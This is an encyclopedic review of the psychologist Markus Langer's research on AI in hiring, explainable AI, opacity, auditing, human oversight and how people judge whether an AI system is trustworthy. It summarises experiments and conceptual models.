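# Markus Langer's research on human oversight, trust and explainable AI

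## Markus Langer's career and his studies of AI in hiring

Markus Langer is a German work and organizational psychologist and a professor at the University of Freiburg. He studies the effects of organizations using artificial intelligence in decisions that matter to people, such as hiring. His research covers how the people affected react, how far users trust a system, what they need to understand about it, and whether anyone notices when it goes wrong. His early research was on job interviews, where several of the questions in his later work on explanation and oversight first came up.

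### Career and collaborators

According to his University of Freiburg staff page, *Prof. Dr. Markus Langer*, Langer did his doctoral research at Saarland University from 2015 to 2018. He stayed there as a postdoctoral researcher until January 2023, apart from half a year at the University of Minnesota. He then held short posts at Marburg and Göttingen before taking the Freiburg chair of work and organizational psychology in February 2024. His doctoral supervisor, the psychologist Cornelius König, co-wrote most of the hiring studies with him. In his dissertation, *Investigating Technologically Advanced Job Interview Approaches*, Langer (2018) collected five studies and argued that companies had adopted new interview technology faster than researchers had examined it.

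In 2024 the International Union of Psychological Science gave Langer its early-career award for applied science, which it presents only every four years. In the press release from the German Psychological Society (DGPs), *International bedeutendste Auszeichnung im Bereich Nachwuchswissenschaftler Psychologie geht an Prof. Dr. Markus Langer* (2024), he recalls hearing early on that interdisciplinary work on AI offered no real research career because it was not really "psychological". In Langer and Steffen's *Let's Talk AI with Markus Langer*, an interview from Langer's time at Göttingen, he says he aims to bring more psychology into AI research and more AI research into psychology. He returned to the first of these aims in 2026, with Bigman and Briker, in a short piece in *Nature Reviews Psychology* titled *Human–AI interaction research needs to be embedded in psychological theory*.

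Much of the interdisciplinary work grew out of Explainable Intelligent Systems, a consortium of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists funded by the Volkswagen Foundation. The research page of his chair, the University of Freiburg's *Forschung*, dates its start to March 2019 and lists the computer scientist Holger Hermanns, the philosopher Eva Schmidt and König among the core team. The state of the literature gave the members a practical reason to join forces. When Explainable Intelligent Systems announced its 2021 model of what explanations of AI are for, it described a vast literature scattered over disciplines that had little contact with one another, and said it often stayed unclear how an explanation would give people what they wanted from it. In the interview with Langer and Steffen, Langer argues that developers who ignore the law may never get their product onto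 the market, that people may not use the product if its developers ignore psychology, and that lawmakers who ignore the technology may regulate something that will never exist.

All of this work uses three terms. Explainable AI, or XAI, covers methods meant to make an AI system or its outputs understandable to people. Trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another party, human or machine, in the expectation that it will do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control it. Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system and intervene when needed, to reduce the risks of its use. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including those used for selecting job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able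 to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for uses such as hiring, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

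### Interviews with a virtual interviewer

Langer's first experiment with automated interviews used the technology to help applicants prepare. In *Dear Computer, Teach Me Manners* (2016), Langer, König and colleagues tested a training program in which a virtual character conducts a practice interview. A depth camera and a microphone recorded the trainee, and software used the recording to control seven signal lights at the edge of the screen, one each for eye contact, smiling, nodding, posture, gesture, loudness and pitch of voice. A light turned red when the trainee needed to change something. The researchers randomly assigned 70 students to either this program or an e-learning course that covered the same content and slightly more. Each student then had a mock interview of 20 to 25 minutes with a trained interviewer who did not know which training the student had received.

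Interviewers rated the performance of students from the virtual training 0.60 standard deviations higher than that of the e-learning group, and their chance of a job offer 0.55 higher. Both are medium-sized effects. The students from the virtual training also reported less interview anxiety, but their confidence in their interview skills did not differ from the other group's. In a statistical test, only nonverbal behavior explained the better ratings; lower anxiety did not. However, the same interviewer scored both nonverbal behavior and performance, so a good general impression could have raised both scores. A second rater, who had worked in a large company's HR department, scored performance in 57 of the recordings, and these scores correlated with the interviewers' at only 0.45. The students were also not tested before the training, so the experiment shows an advantage over e-learning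 but not how much anyone improved.

Langer and colleagues already suspected that applicants would mind if such a character had power over the decision. To study this, they needed a way to measure unease. People regularly call new technology "creepy", but earlier researchers had measured creepiness with a single question, which gives little information about where the feeling comes from. In *Introducing and Testing the Creepiness of Situation Scale (CRoSS)*, Langer and König (2018) split creepiness into two parts. Emotional creepiness is the unpleasant feeling (a sample item is "During this situation, I had a queasy feeling"). Creepy ambiguity is not knowing how to judge the situation or act in it.

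They validated the scale in four studies with 882 American and German participants. In the first, 300 Americans watched a video in which a computer freezes and, before its owner can text a friend for help, a stranger calls and offers to fix it. Answers to 14 draft items fell into the two expected groups, and the researchers cut four items that fitted poorly. A German sample confirmed the two-part structure. In the third study, people who rated a situation as creepier also had more privacy concerns and more anxiety about computers, and saw the situation as less controllable and less transparent. The fourth study did not involve technology. Experimenters approached people in the street by day or at night, and those approached at night reported more creepiness. This result matters for the interview studies because it suggests that the scale measures unease about a situation in general, not merely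 dislike of machines.

Langer, König and Papathanasiou used the scale in *Highly-automated job interviews* (2019). They asked 123 people, three quarters of them students, to imagine that a friend had a job interview coming up, and showed them a video of the friend talking either to a human interviewer over a video link or to a virtual one. Both interviewers detected that the friend was nervous and calmed her down. Half the participants learned that the interview was only training, and the other half that the interviewer, human or virtual, would decide whether the friend got through to the next round.

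Participants thought an applicant had less control over the automated interview, and they found it more ambiguous but not more emotionally creepy. A small difference in privacy concerns was no longer significant once Langer and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they had run. The difference in fairness just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .051), but in a further analysis, lower fairness and a weaker sense of human warmth accounted for the lower overall rating of the automated interview. The evidence that the stakes matter is weaker than the paper's title may suggest. Participants rated the automated interview worse when a job depended on it, notably on fairness, but none of these differences remained significant after the same kind of correction, and Langer and colleagues ask for caution in reading them.

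Watching a friend's interview is a milder experience than being interviewed. A footnote in the same paper gives more telling data, from a follow-up in which 69 women were interviewed live by either a virtual or a human interviewer and all received negative feedback afterwards.

| Outcome, automated compared with human interviewer | 123 observers of a video | 69 women in a live interview |
|---|---|---|
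| Perceived control | lower | lower |
| Fairness | no significant difference | lower |
| Social presence (human warmth) | no significant difference | lower |
| Polite, respectful treatment | no significant difference | lower |
| Same treatment for every applicant | no significant difference | higher |
| Privacy concerns | higher, but not after correction | no significant difference |

In the live version, ratings differed most on social presence, where the type of interviewer explained about 19 percent of the variation. In both studies, the virtual face always appeared together with a machine making the decision, so their effects cannot be separated.

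Other results on fairness are mixed. One paper in the *AIRES 2021 Research Conference* (2021) lists several studies in which applicants judged AI interviews less fair than interviews with a person, and several others, three of them by Langer and König with different colleagues, that found no difference. Most of the studies that found no difference in fairness still found that people liked the AI interview less. In *Highly automated interviews*, Langer, König, Sanchez and Samadi varied the type of organization and found negligible effects. Students and employees also reacted similarly.

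Two of the studies in Langer's dissertation tested whether a company could soften applicants' reactions by explaining its use of the technology. The results were mixed, so he described the relation between information and acceptance as complex. Telling applicants why the company used the technology worked better than telling them how the process ran. The second study later appeared as a journal article, *Spare me the details* (Langer, Baum and colleagues, 2021), whose co-authors included Kevin Baum, Daniel Oster and Timo Speith, from philosophy and computer science.

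### The work of the person who selects

In *Changing the means of managerial work*, Langer, König and Busch (2020) studied how a system's recommendations affect the job of the person choosing whom to hire. They had 122 people, again mostly students, play a hiring manager for a telecommunications company. In each of five rounds, participants could listen to recordings of about a minute each from six applicants and had to pick one. A control group of 42 worked alone. Another 36 saw an automated ranking before they heard the recordings. The remaining 44 made a first choice, then saw the ranking and could change their minds. The ranking rated two applicants as good fits, two as medium and two as poor. It was always right, but the researchers did not tell participants this.

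Participants who saw the ranking after their own review were more satisfied with their decisions than the other two groups, by 0.46 standard deviations, and their confidence in their ability to select staff rose faster over the five rounds. Seeing the ranking first brought no such benefit. By the third round, average satisfaction was 5.56 out of 7 with the ranking first, 5.61 with no ranking and 5.98 with the ranking last. All three groups felt about equally responsible for their decisions, and seeing the ranking first did not save time.

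The ranking did not clearly improve choices either. In the first round, 76 percent of those working alone picked one of the two best applicants, compared with 92 percent of those who saw the ranking first and 87 percent of those who saw it last, but the difference was not statistically significant. From the fourth round on, nearly everyone chose well, which left no room for a system to help.

Langer and colleagues suggest that people who review the files themselves before seeing the ranking keep their autonomy and then treat the ranking as feedback. They also raise the less flattering possibility that participants liked being told they were right, since the late ranking confirmed their first choice in 84 percent of cases. A system that was often wrong might have confused them or led them to abandon good decisions. The satisfaction result is also slightly weaker evidence because the researchers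 changed that hypothesis after registering the study, having originally predicted that an early ranking would lower satisfaction. The experiment does support the view that the timing of a recommendation is a design choice that affects the person who receives it. It cannot show whether reviewing the files first protects people from bad recommendations, because it included none. A later experiment on biased preselection comes closer to addressing that question.

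### Automated and augmented decisions

Langer and Landers (2021) reviewed such studies in *The future of artificial intelligence at work*, shifting attention from decision-makers to the people affected by decisions (second parties) and to observers (third parties). They cover both automation, where the system's output is the decision, and augmentation, where a person decides with the system's help. In these terms, the virtual interviewer that could reject applicants is an example of automation, and the ranking is an example of augmentation. The 123 people who watched the video were third parties, and the 69 women in the live interview were second parties.

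The evidence on automated hiring leans negative among both groups, with the disagreement over fairness described above. The task matters too: M. K. Lee (2018) found that people objected more to automated decisions about hiring than about work schedules. Applicants seem to react less negatively to augmentation. In online experiments, Lavanchy and colleagues (2023) found that people in the role of applicants considered hiring by algorithm less fair than hiring by a person, or by a person with an algorithm's help, even when the outcome favoured them. But Langer and colleagues cite two earlier experiments, one in medicine and one in personnel selection, which suggest that onlookers give a decision-maker less credit when a support system is involved. An employer who keeps a human in charge may therefore reduce applicants' sense of unfairness but lower the hiring manager's standing.

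It is hard to say how much of this still holds. Many participants imagined a situation or watched someone else in it, and the studies used technology from the late 2010s, when a virtual interviewer reacted to smiles and pauses according to rules its designers had written. In the interview with Langer and Steffen, Langer admits that around 2018 he doubted AI would soon interact naturally with people, and that ChatGPT surprised him.

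Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran a field experiment with a recruitment company, reported in *Voice AI in Firms*. They randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally, and 78 percent of those with a choice took the AI. In every group, however, human recruiters evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire. The result therefore weakens the older finding that people dislike talking to a machine interviewer, but it has little bearing on the finding about machines that make the hiring decision.

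## What explanations of AI are for and how to judge them

Telling applicants about the technology that assesses them had mixed effects in Langer's early studies. To predict when an explanation will help, researchers first have to say what it should achieve and for whom. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (2021) proposes a model for doing this. Langer, Daniel Oster and Timo Speith share first authorship, and the five other authors include Baum, Hermanns and Schmidt. The paper is conceptual, with a literature review and an argument but no experiment.

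### From explanation to outcome

In the model, an explainability approach, such as an XAI method, provides explanatory information. A stakeholder, meaning anyone with an interest in the system, uses this information to understand the system better. That understanding then affects how far the stakeholder's desiderata are satisfied. The paper uses "desiderata" to mean people's interests, goals, expectations, needs and demands regarding a system.

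Langer and colleagues think explanations provide all their other benefits by increasing understanding. Other researchers had sometimes treated understanding as one benefit among many.

Langer and his co-authors distinguish five classes of stakeholders. Developers want to verify that a system works as intended. Deployers, who decide to introduce the system, want people to accept it. Users, such as recruiters, want to know how far to trust it. Affected parties, such as job applicants, want fair treatment. Regulators want to be able to establish who is accountable for a mistake. One person can belong to several classes, and a novice developer may need something different from an expert.

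These examples come from a list of 29 desiderata that the team drew from more than 100 publications. Most of those publications only asserted that explanations would help. For acceptance, 27 publications made the claim without investigating it, and two tested it. Where a publication did not say who held a desideratum, the team assigned the desideratum to a class of stakeholders, mostly by common sense. The list is therefore better evidence of what researchers hope for than of what stakeholders want.

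The paper usefully distinguishes two ways of satisfying a desideratum. A desideratum is substantially satisfied when the system has the desired property, such as fairness, and epistemically satisfied when the stakeholder can judge whether it does. Explanations can contribute to epistemic satisfaction of any desideratum, but their effect on substantial satisfaction varies. A recruiter who understands a recommendation can also decide more independently, so both kinds of satisfaction increase. An explanation can help a regulator see that a system breaks ethical rules, but this does not make the system more ethical. With trust, an explanation can increase epistemic satisfaction while reducing substantial satisfaction, because someone who understands a system's flaws may trust it less.

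Context affects how much people learn from information and what that understanding does for them. Time pressure and a heavy workload can reduce learning. People ask for more explanation when an outcome is bad for them. Langer and colleagues cite an experiment by R. F. Kizilcec in which explanatory information changed how fair people thought a process was only when the outcome violated their expectations.

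### One hiring system, three people

In a hypothetical case, a company uses software to score recorded job interviews. A recruiter rejects an applicant who got a low score, the applicant complains, and a regulator investigates. The recruiter, the applicant and the regulator all want to understand the same system, but they need different things from an explanation.

| | Rejected applicant | Recruiter | Regulator |
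|---|---|---|---|
| Desideratum | A fair decision in this case | Trust that matches the system's reliability | Fair treatment of all groups |
| Understanding needed | What lowered the score, and whether gender or ethnicity played a part | When scores are likely to be wrong | How scores differ between groups, and why |
| Explanatory information | The features that most affected this score | Conditions that cause errors, such as poor sound | A comparison of groups and the influence of protected attributes |
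| Explainability approach | A local method, which explains a single output | Tests of how robust the scores are | A global method, which describes the system's overall behavior, with an expert to interpret it |

The table starts with the desideratum and ends with the method, the order Langer and colleagues recommend for choosing or designing an explanation. Companies can easily do the reverse and start with whatever method is available. If this company buys a local method that lists the most important features for each applicant, the chain fails at its first link, because the method gives the regulator little of the information it needs about how the software treats groups.

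Accurate information may still fail to produce understanding. The applicant might read that variation in voice pitch counted against them and not know what that means. The recruiter might have forty files to review before lunch and skip the explanation. Adding detail could make things worse, since details that help an expert can confuse a novice.

Even full understanding may not produce the desired outcome. Suppose the regulator finds that the software gives one ethnic group lower scores for no good reason. The regulator can now judge the system's fairness, but the system stays unfair until a developer changes the software. One person's understanding can also conflict with another's goals. Applicants who learn exactly what raises a score can rehearse it, and the company's test may then stop identifying suitable people.

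The model helps diagnose such failures. If applicants still complain after the company has introduced explanations, its managers can check each link before concluding that explanations do not work. The model is harder to test as a theory. A failed explanation rarely counts against it, because context can alter the effects of information and of understanding, and Langer and colleagues accept that nobody can anticipate every contextual influence.

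### Why personnel systems are opaque

*Introducing a Multi-Stakeholder Perspective on Opacity, Transparency and Strategies to Reduce Opacity* (Langer and König, 2021) applies the same five classes to personnel management. A system is opaque to people who do not know or cannot understand its inputs, cannot see how inputs lead to outputs, and receive no further explanation of the result. Following J. Burrell, Langer and König give three causes of opacity and match each with a remedy.

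AI systems can be hard to understand partly because of how they are built. Software that evaluates interviews may combine a program that extracts words and facial movements with another that compares them with data on earlier applicants. Making one program transparent may not reveal what the other does. Every word and video frame can supply data, which may lose any obvious meaning as the software condenses it. If the software uses a neural network, which learns patterns from examples, even its developers may not be able to follow how it reaches its results. The technical remedies are to build a simpler model that people can read directly, or to add a method that extracts an explanation afterwards. Such a method might show that, with one more year of experience, an applicant would have got an interview.

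The second cause of opacity is lack of knowledge, and technical remedies do little for people who don't know enough to use them. Even a linear regression, one of the simplest statistical models, can be opaque to someone with no background in statistics. Training could help personnel staff, but Langer and König found that it was still unknown how training affects the way people use these systems in practice. They also noted that computer scientists had mostly designed explanation methods for developers, and that there were almost no studies with non-experts in management.

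The third cause is intention. A company may conceal how its system works to protect a product from competitors, to stop applicants from gaming a test, or to keep control over its workers. In such cases the law may have to compel disclosure. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but companies have a lot of room to interpret that wording. Publishing source code would satisfy some demands for openness, but most applicants would learn nothing from it.

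Langer and König see both benefits and drawbacks in opacity. A recruiter may work faster without extra information but will struggle to explain a rejection to an applicant. When software assigns gig workers' tasks and pay, opacity can reduce their sense of control over their work, yet some workers discover and exploit features that even the developers did not know about. Opacity can also make developers slower to notice when changes in the applicants or the job mean a system needs updating. More transparency will therefore help some of these people and harm others, and a company or lawmaker has to decide whose interests should come first.

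### Audits and tests

Independent auditors could partly resolve this conflict by inspecting a system and reporting to regulators without revealing its workings to competitors. In *Explainability Auditing for Intelligent Systems*, Langer, Baum and colleagues (2021) proposed that auditors examine explainability in its own right. Otherwise, users may find out only after some experience that they do not understand a system, and regulators only after it has caused harm.

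The proposal combines four perspectives:

- **Technical:** whether the explanations describe the system's decision process truthfully, whether they can adapt to different stakeholders, and whether any loss of accuracy for the sake of explainability is justified.
- **Psychological:** whether people understand the information and can use it in their situation, and whether it is honest or merely steers their behavior.
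- **Legal:** whether the system complies with data protection law and other rules.
- **Ethical:** whether the explanations let a human decision-maker take responsibility, reveal discrimination, and allow affected people to contest a decision.

A certificate could then show others that a system had passed. But Langer and colleagues give only a rough list of what to examine and leave the procedures to later work. Without agreed standards, two auditors could examine the same hiring software and reach different verdicts.

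An auditor also needs a way to measure whether people understand an explanation. Researchers commonly sort evaluation methods by who takes part: experts doing real tasks, laypeople doing simplified ones, or nobody, as in mathematical tests. In *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Speith and Langer (2023) added a classification based on the steps of the 2021 model. It sorts methods by whether they test the explanatory information, the understanding it produces, or the satisfaction of desiderata.

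Researchers often test the information in an explanation by measuring its fidelity, which is how accurately it reflects what the system does. They can also ask people whether the explanation is satisfying or detailed enough. An explanation can do well on both measures and still leave people no better informed about the system.

Tests of understanding come closer to the goal, but some are weak. Some researchers measure a model's size instead, assuming that smaller models are easier to understand, although some large models are more comprehensible than smaller ones. Others ask people whether they understand, but people can be wrong about this, as follow-up questions may reveal. A better method is to have people do something that requires understanding, such as predicting what the system will recommend for a given applicant.

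Researchers can also measure a desideratum directly, for instance trust or the quality of decisions. This shows whether people got what they wanted, but not why. An explanation might raise trust just because its presence suggests that the output has a justification. Speith and Langer note that researchers rarely test whether better understanding caused such effects. The examples they classified, most taken from one earlier review, included no method for measuring desiderata without human participants.

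Their argument implies that a vendor in the hiring case could truthfully report that its explanations are accurate and that recruiters like them, even though nobody has checked whether recruiters now make better choices. A full evaluation would test all three steps.

Recent research suggests that this is still uncommon. Like the 2021 model, *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, separates producing facts about an AI model from a person's interpretation of them. According to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), automatic tests without human participants still dominate the field. It cites a review of 381 papers on explainable AI, only 5 percent of which explicitly focused on evaluating the methods in more depth.

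*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defends automatic tests. Studies with people are slow and expensive, and human judgments vary, so researchers can use automatic tests to decide which methods deserve a human study. An explanation that fails such a test could harm people and should not reach that stage. This is a good argument for screening, and it is compatible with Speith and Langer's scheme. But passing the screen is not evidence that anyone understands more or decides better. The automatic tests also found no method for scoring the influence of each part of the input that did best on every property. Testing the central claim of the 2021 model, that explanations improve outcomes by improving understanding, requires studies that measure understanding and outcomes in the same people.

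### Explanations for people who are turned down

Most research on the effects of explanations has concerned users, who can ignore a system's output, rather than affected people such as applicants, who have to live with the consequences. Langer and Valera (2024), in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, describe the results of the few studies of affected people as mixed. Explanations improved reactions in some studies, made no difference in others and occasionally made reactions worse.

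Their example of a study that found no effect is *What to Expect from Opening up 'Black Boxes'?* (Schlicker, Langer and colleagues, 2021), an experiment on scheduling decisions in healthcare. Schlicker and colleagues compared a human with an automated decision-maker, each under three explanation conditions, one of which was no explanation. They then compared how just the decision seemed to the people affected across the six combinations.

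Langer and Valera cite a 2018 experiment by Langer, König and Fitili on what applicants learn about selection technology, *Information as a double-edged sword*, as an example of a negative effect. The 2021 model paper also describes a study by Langer's group in which additional information made an automated selection system seem more transparent but less acceptable. A regulator who wants transparency and a company that wants acceptance would draw opposite conclusions from that result.

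Langer and Valera, a computer scientist at Saarland University, suspected that people want to know what to do next after bad news, and that many explanations had failed to tell them. They asked 138 people to imagine that AI systems at five banks had rejected their application for a home loan. Each participant read all five rejection letters in random order. One letter gave no explanation. Two gave a reason, either an insufficient bank balance or insufficient income. The other two told the applicant what would improve their chances, which was a 10 percent higher income in one letter and asking for a 10 percent smaller loan in the other. After each letter, participants rated the bank and the decision on five-point scales.

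| Difference in rating | Any explanation compared with none | Advice compared with a reason | Advice to borrow less compared with advice to earn more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived actionability | +1.71 | +0.63 | +0.39 |
| Attractiveness of the bank | +0.87 | +0.38 | −0.20 |
| Fairness of the decision | +1.05 | +0.32 | no significant difference |
| Informational justice (quality of the explanation) | +1.42 | +0.42 | no significant difference |
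| Procedural justice (quality of the process) | +0.71 | +0.10 | no significant difference |

Giving any explanation made by far the largest difference. Advice added a smaller benefit, and its effect on procedural justice was no longer significant once the researchers took into account whether participants had ever applied for a loan. Participants agreed that advice to borrow less was easier to follow than advice to earn more, but they liked the bank less when it gave that advice. The researchers had expected them to prefer the easier advice. Langer and Valera suggest that people have a reason for requesting a certain amount, and that a bank telling them to ask for less sounds unattractive.

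These results call for caution because the advice also told participants more about how the system worked, so they may have valued the extra insight rather than the ability to act. Nobody had really lost a loan, and seeing all five letters may have sharpened the contrast between them. Because of an error in the materials, one of the stated reasons concerned the bank balance instead of the loan amount, so the researchers could not test one of their planned hypotheses.

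Advice can also help people game a system, and someone who follows it and is rejected again may react particularly badly. Which advice is actionable differs from person to person. In a study by R. Singh and colleagues that Langer and Valera cite, participants considered it impolite to tell people to raise their income by changing jobs. Langer and Valera suggest letting applicants say what they can change, or offering them several options.

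The distinction between substantial and epistemic satisfaction suggests a more basic objection. Participants rated a rejection as fairer when it came with a sentence of explanation, although they could not check whether the decision was fair or the sentence true. The explanation did not necessarily make the system fairer or help them judge its fairness. A company could use the same effect to make unfair decisions more acceptable, so an audit should also check whether explanations are honest.

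Kolářová and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people who have a right to challenge a system's decisions should receive justifications as well as a description of how the system works. Justifications are reasons to think that the decision was right. A rejected applicant could dispute these reasons, whereas advice about the next application assumes that the rejection stands.

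The EU AI Act's *Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* covers decisions based on most kinds of high-risk AI system, if they significantly affect a person in a way the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention advice, so a rejected applicant could receive everything it requires without learning how to do better next time.

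## How people judge whether an AI system deserves trust

Many researchers in explainable AI expect explanations to increase people's trust in a system. In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (2021), Kästner, Langer and colleagues argue that they often do not, and that engineers should aim for trustworthiness instead. They cite experiments in which explanations left trust unchanged or lowered it. Kizilcec, for instance, found that too much information eroded trust. The healthcare scheduling experiment described earlier is less direct evidence because it measured how just people thought a decision was, which usually goes along with trust but is not the same thing.

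They point out that an explanation cannot raise the trust of people who already trust a system fully. An explanation may also reveal a flaw or be too hard to follow, both possibilities in the 2021 stakeholder model.

Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, argue on philosophical grounds that explainability fosters trust. They draw on an account of trust as "anti-monitoring" and connect a person's grounds for considering an AI system trustworthy with the need to monitor it during use. Their argument is compatible with an experiment in which explanations leave most people's trust unchanged, because an explanation can give someone good grounds for trust even if their trust stays the same.

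Kästner and colleagues call a system trustworthy to a person, in a given context, if it works properly there and the person would be justified in believing that it does. A new cancer detection system might therefore be trustworthy to the engineer who knows it in detail but not to an oncologist friend who has no insight into it. People can also trust a system that isn't trustworthy, as when a judge relies on racist software, or distrust one that is, as when an elderly driver is suspicious of a navigation system that works well.

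Kästner and colleagues give trustworthiness priority over trust, though ideally a system would have both. Designers can control how a system works and what evidence they supply with it, but have little control over a user's attitudes, past experiences or friends' opinions. Untrustworthy software in a courtroom will also do more harm than trustworthy software, whether or not the judge trusts it. Finally, people may lose trust in a poor system when it fails, but they can come to trust a good one over time. Explanations are still useful on this view because they can give people reason to believe that a system works properly. Kästner and colleagues deliberately leave "works properly" vague, and they don't settle how trustworthiness could be measured.

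### The Trustworthiness Assessment Model

Earlier models of trust started from how trustworthy a system seems to someone, without describing how that impression forms. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), including Langer, try to explain this in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, a conceptual paper that reports no data. They separate five things that researchers often treat as the same. The table adapts one of their examples, in which software identifies melanoma with 95 percent accuracy on light skin and 80 percent on dark skin. A patient with dark skin wants at least 90 percent.

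| Concept | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual trustworthiness | How well the system's real characteristics meet a person's standards | The software falls short of what the patient wants |
| Perceived trustworthiness | The person's own estimate of this | The patient has read "95 percent accurate" and thinks the software is good enough |
| Propensity to trust | A fairly stable tendency to trust, whatever the system | The patient generally trusts machines and needs little evidence |
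| Trust | Willingness to be vulnerable to what the system does | The patient is willing to depend on the result |
| Trusting behavior | Acting on that willingness | The patient accepts an all-clear and does not see a specialist |

In the model, a person's estimate consists of signs that the system meets their standards, signs that it does not, and remaining uncertainty. Someone who knows nothing about a system has only uncertainty. People start to trust once the favorable part is large enough, and those with a high propensity to trust need less of it. Whether they act on their trust also depends on the stakes. The patient might trust the software and still get a second opinion, because a missed melanoma can be fatal. People may also follow a system without trusting it, because they are short of time or everyone else follows it. Researchers therefore cannot infer trust directly from behavior.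 They also need better questionnaires, since a widely used trust scale mixes items on trustworthiness, trust and familiarity.

People cannot observe trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues, meaning any observable information about the system. Schlicker and colleagues took this idea from psychological research on how people judge personality. For example, someone who meets a talkative person in colorful clothes may conclude that they are extraverted. According to the psychologist David Funder, the accuracy of such a judgment depends on the relevance, availability, detection and utilization of cues. When people judge an AI system, relevance and availability depend on the system, while detection and utilization depend on the person judging it.

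Suppose a dermatologist is deciding whether to rely on the melanoma software for a patient with dark skin. The software's error rate on dark skin is a highly relevant cue. The manufacturer's reputation is less relevant, and a friendly, humanlike interface may have nothing to do with accuracy. The relevant cue also has to be available, and the manufacturer may have published only one error rate for all patients. If it did publish the rate for dark skin, the dermatologist still has to detect it, which is unlikely in a busy clinic if it is behind a faint link. The dermatologist then has to use it correctly. Someone who has just seen the software get five cases right may give those cases more weight than a test on thousands of patients. Laypeople seem to make this mistake, and errors early in a person's experience with a system seem to count for more than later ones.

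A failure at any of these points can make the judgment inaccurate, and each failure needs a different remedy. For example, training the dermatologist would not help if the manufacturer had never tested the software on dark skin.

### How one judgment becomes a cue for the next

Most people never test an AI system themselves and depend on what others say about it. Schlicker and colleagues call this information secondary cues, as opposed to primary cues, which come directly from the system. Secondary cues save effort, but they reflect the standards of whoever produced them.

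The developer of the melanoma software might consider it trustworthy because it beats the best existing system on a standard set of images. The developer reports its overall accuracy to a certification body, which runs its own tests and awards a label. The hospital's managers see the label, expect the software to save money, and recommend it to staff. A patient then sees the label and a confident doctor. Everyone in this chain may have judged sensibly by their own standards, although nobody checked how well the software works on dark skin. Information can also go back to the developer, as when a doctor reports errors and the developer improves the software. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that a "trustworthy AI" label come with a summary of the standards behind it, so that people can compare them with their own.

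Labels may influence trust less than this example suggests. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) used the model in an experiment with 520 people, who imagined investing inherited money through an online bank. Some had a certified human adviser. The others had an automated adviser that came with no assurance, a certificate of unbiased processes, or a mathematical proof that it would respect their investment preferences. The kind of assurance had almost no effect on trust. Trust changed substantially when participants learned whether the investment had succeeded or failed, although a single result is weak evidence of an adviser's quality. The proof, however, covered only whether the adviser would follow their preferences, not whether it would make them money.

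Who provides a system may matter more. In *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 526 students and employees at a German university that offered its own version of a commercial chatbot, with changes mainly to the interface. The 116 who used both this chatbot and ChatGPT trusted the university's more, and thought it protected their privacy better and made up fewer things. The researchers suggest that the university's logo and colors served as cues for trust, but they did not vary these features experimentally. Some of the perceived difference may also be real, since the university's version excluded chats from model training.

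Even the name for a system can be a cue. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues tested this in two experiments in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), which they presented at the CHI conference in 2022. In the first, 397 people each rated one of ten terms, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer" and "robot", on properties such as complexity and controllability. They also compared the thing named with a human on 13 tasks, from weather forecasts to medical diagnosis. Most of the terms came from Langer and Landers' review. In the second, 622 people read a story from M. K. Lee's 2018 study in which either "a manager" or a system described by one of six terms assigned a maintenance task to a factory worker or evaluated a call center employee.

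The choice of term changed how participants perceived the system's properties, such as its complexity, and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. Participants knew almost nothing else about the system, so the name probably mattered more than it would with a familiar tool. But many studies of reactions to AI give participants equally little information, so the results of two studies may differ partly because one used the term "algorithm" and the other "computer program". A company could also choose whichever word makes its product sound best.

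All these results fit the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, but the opposite results would fit it too. If the certificate had raised trust, researchers could have said that people detected and used the cue. The model helps researchers locate a failure, but it does not yet predict which cues people will rely on. Schlicker and colleagues leave that question to experiments.

### Calibrated trust and personal standards

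Researchers often say the aim is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. Schlicker and colleagues object that it is unclear what degree of trust would match, say, 95 percent accuracy. Other researchers say trust is calibrated when people estimate a system's trustworthiness correctly, or when they accept its correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. Schlicker and colleagues would call the first an accurate assessment and the second calibrated behavior.

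They also distinguish an accurate judgment from a justified one. If the dermatologist used every available cue sensibly but the manufacturer had hidden the software's weakness, the judgment would be justified but wrong. Blaming the dermatologist for poor calibration would be unfair, and less useful than making the missing information available.

The weakest part of the model is actual trustworthiness. To find out whether someone's judgment of a system is accurate, a researcher has to compare it with the system's actual trustworthiness, which depends on both the system's characteristics and the person's standards. Tests reveal the characteristics only in part, and people may be unable to say what their standards are. Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge both problems and point out that psychologists also study intelligence and personality without observing them directly. But an intelligence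 test measures everyone against the same standard, whereas this model needs a separate standard for each person and task. An experimenter could avoid these problems by fixing a system's error rate and telling participants what rate is acceptable, but this would cover only one aspect of trustworthiness and would replace participants' own standards with the experimenter's.

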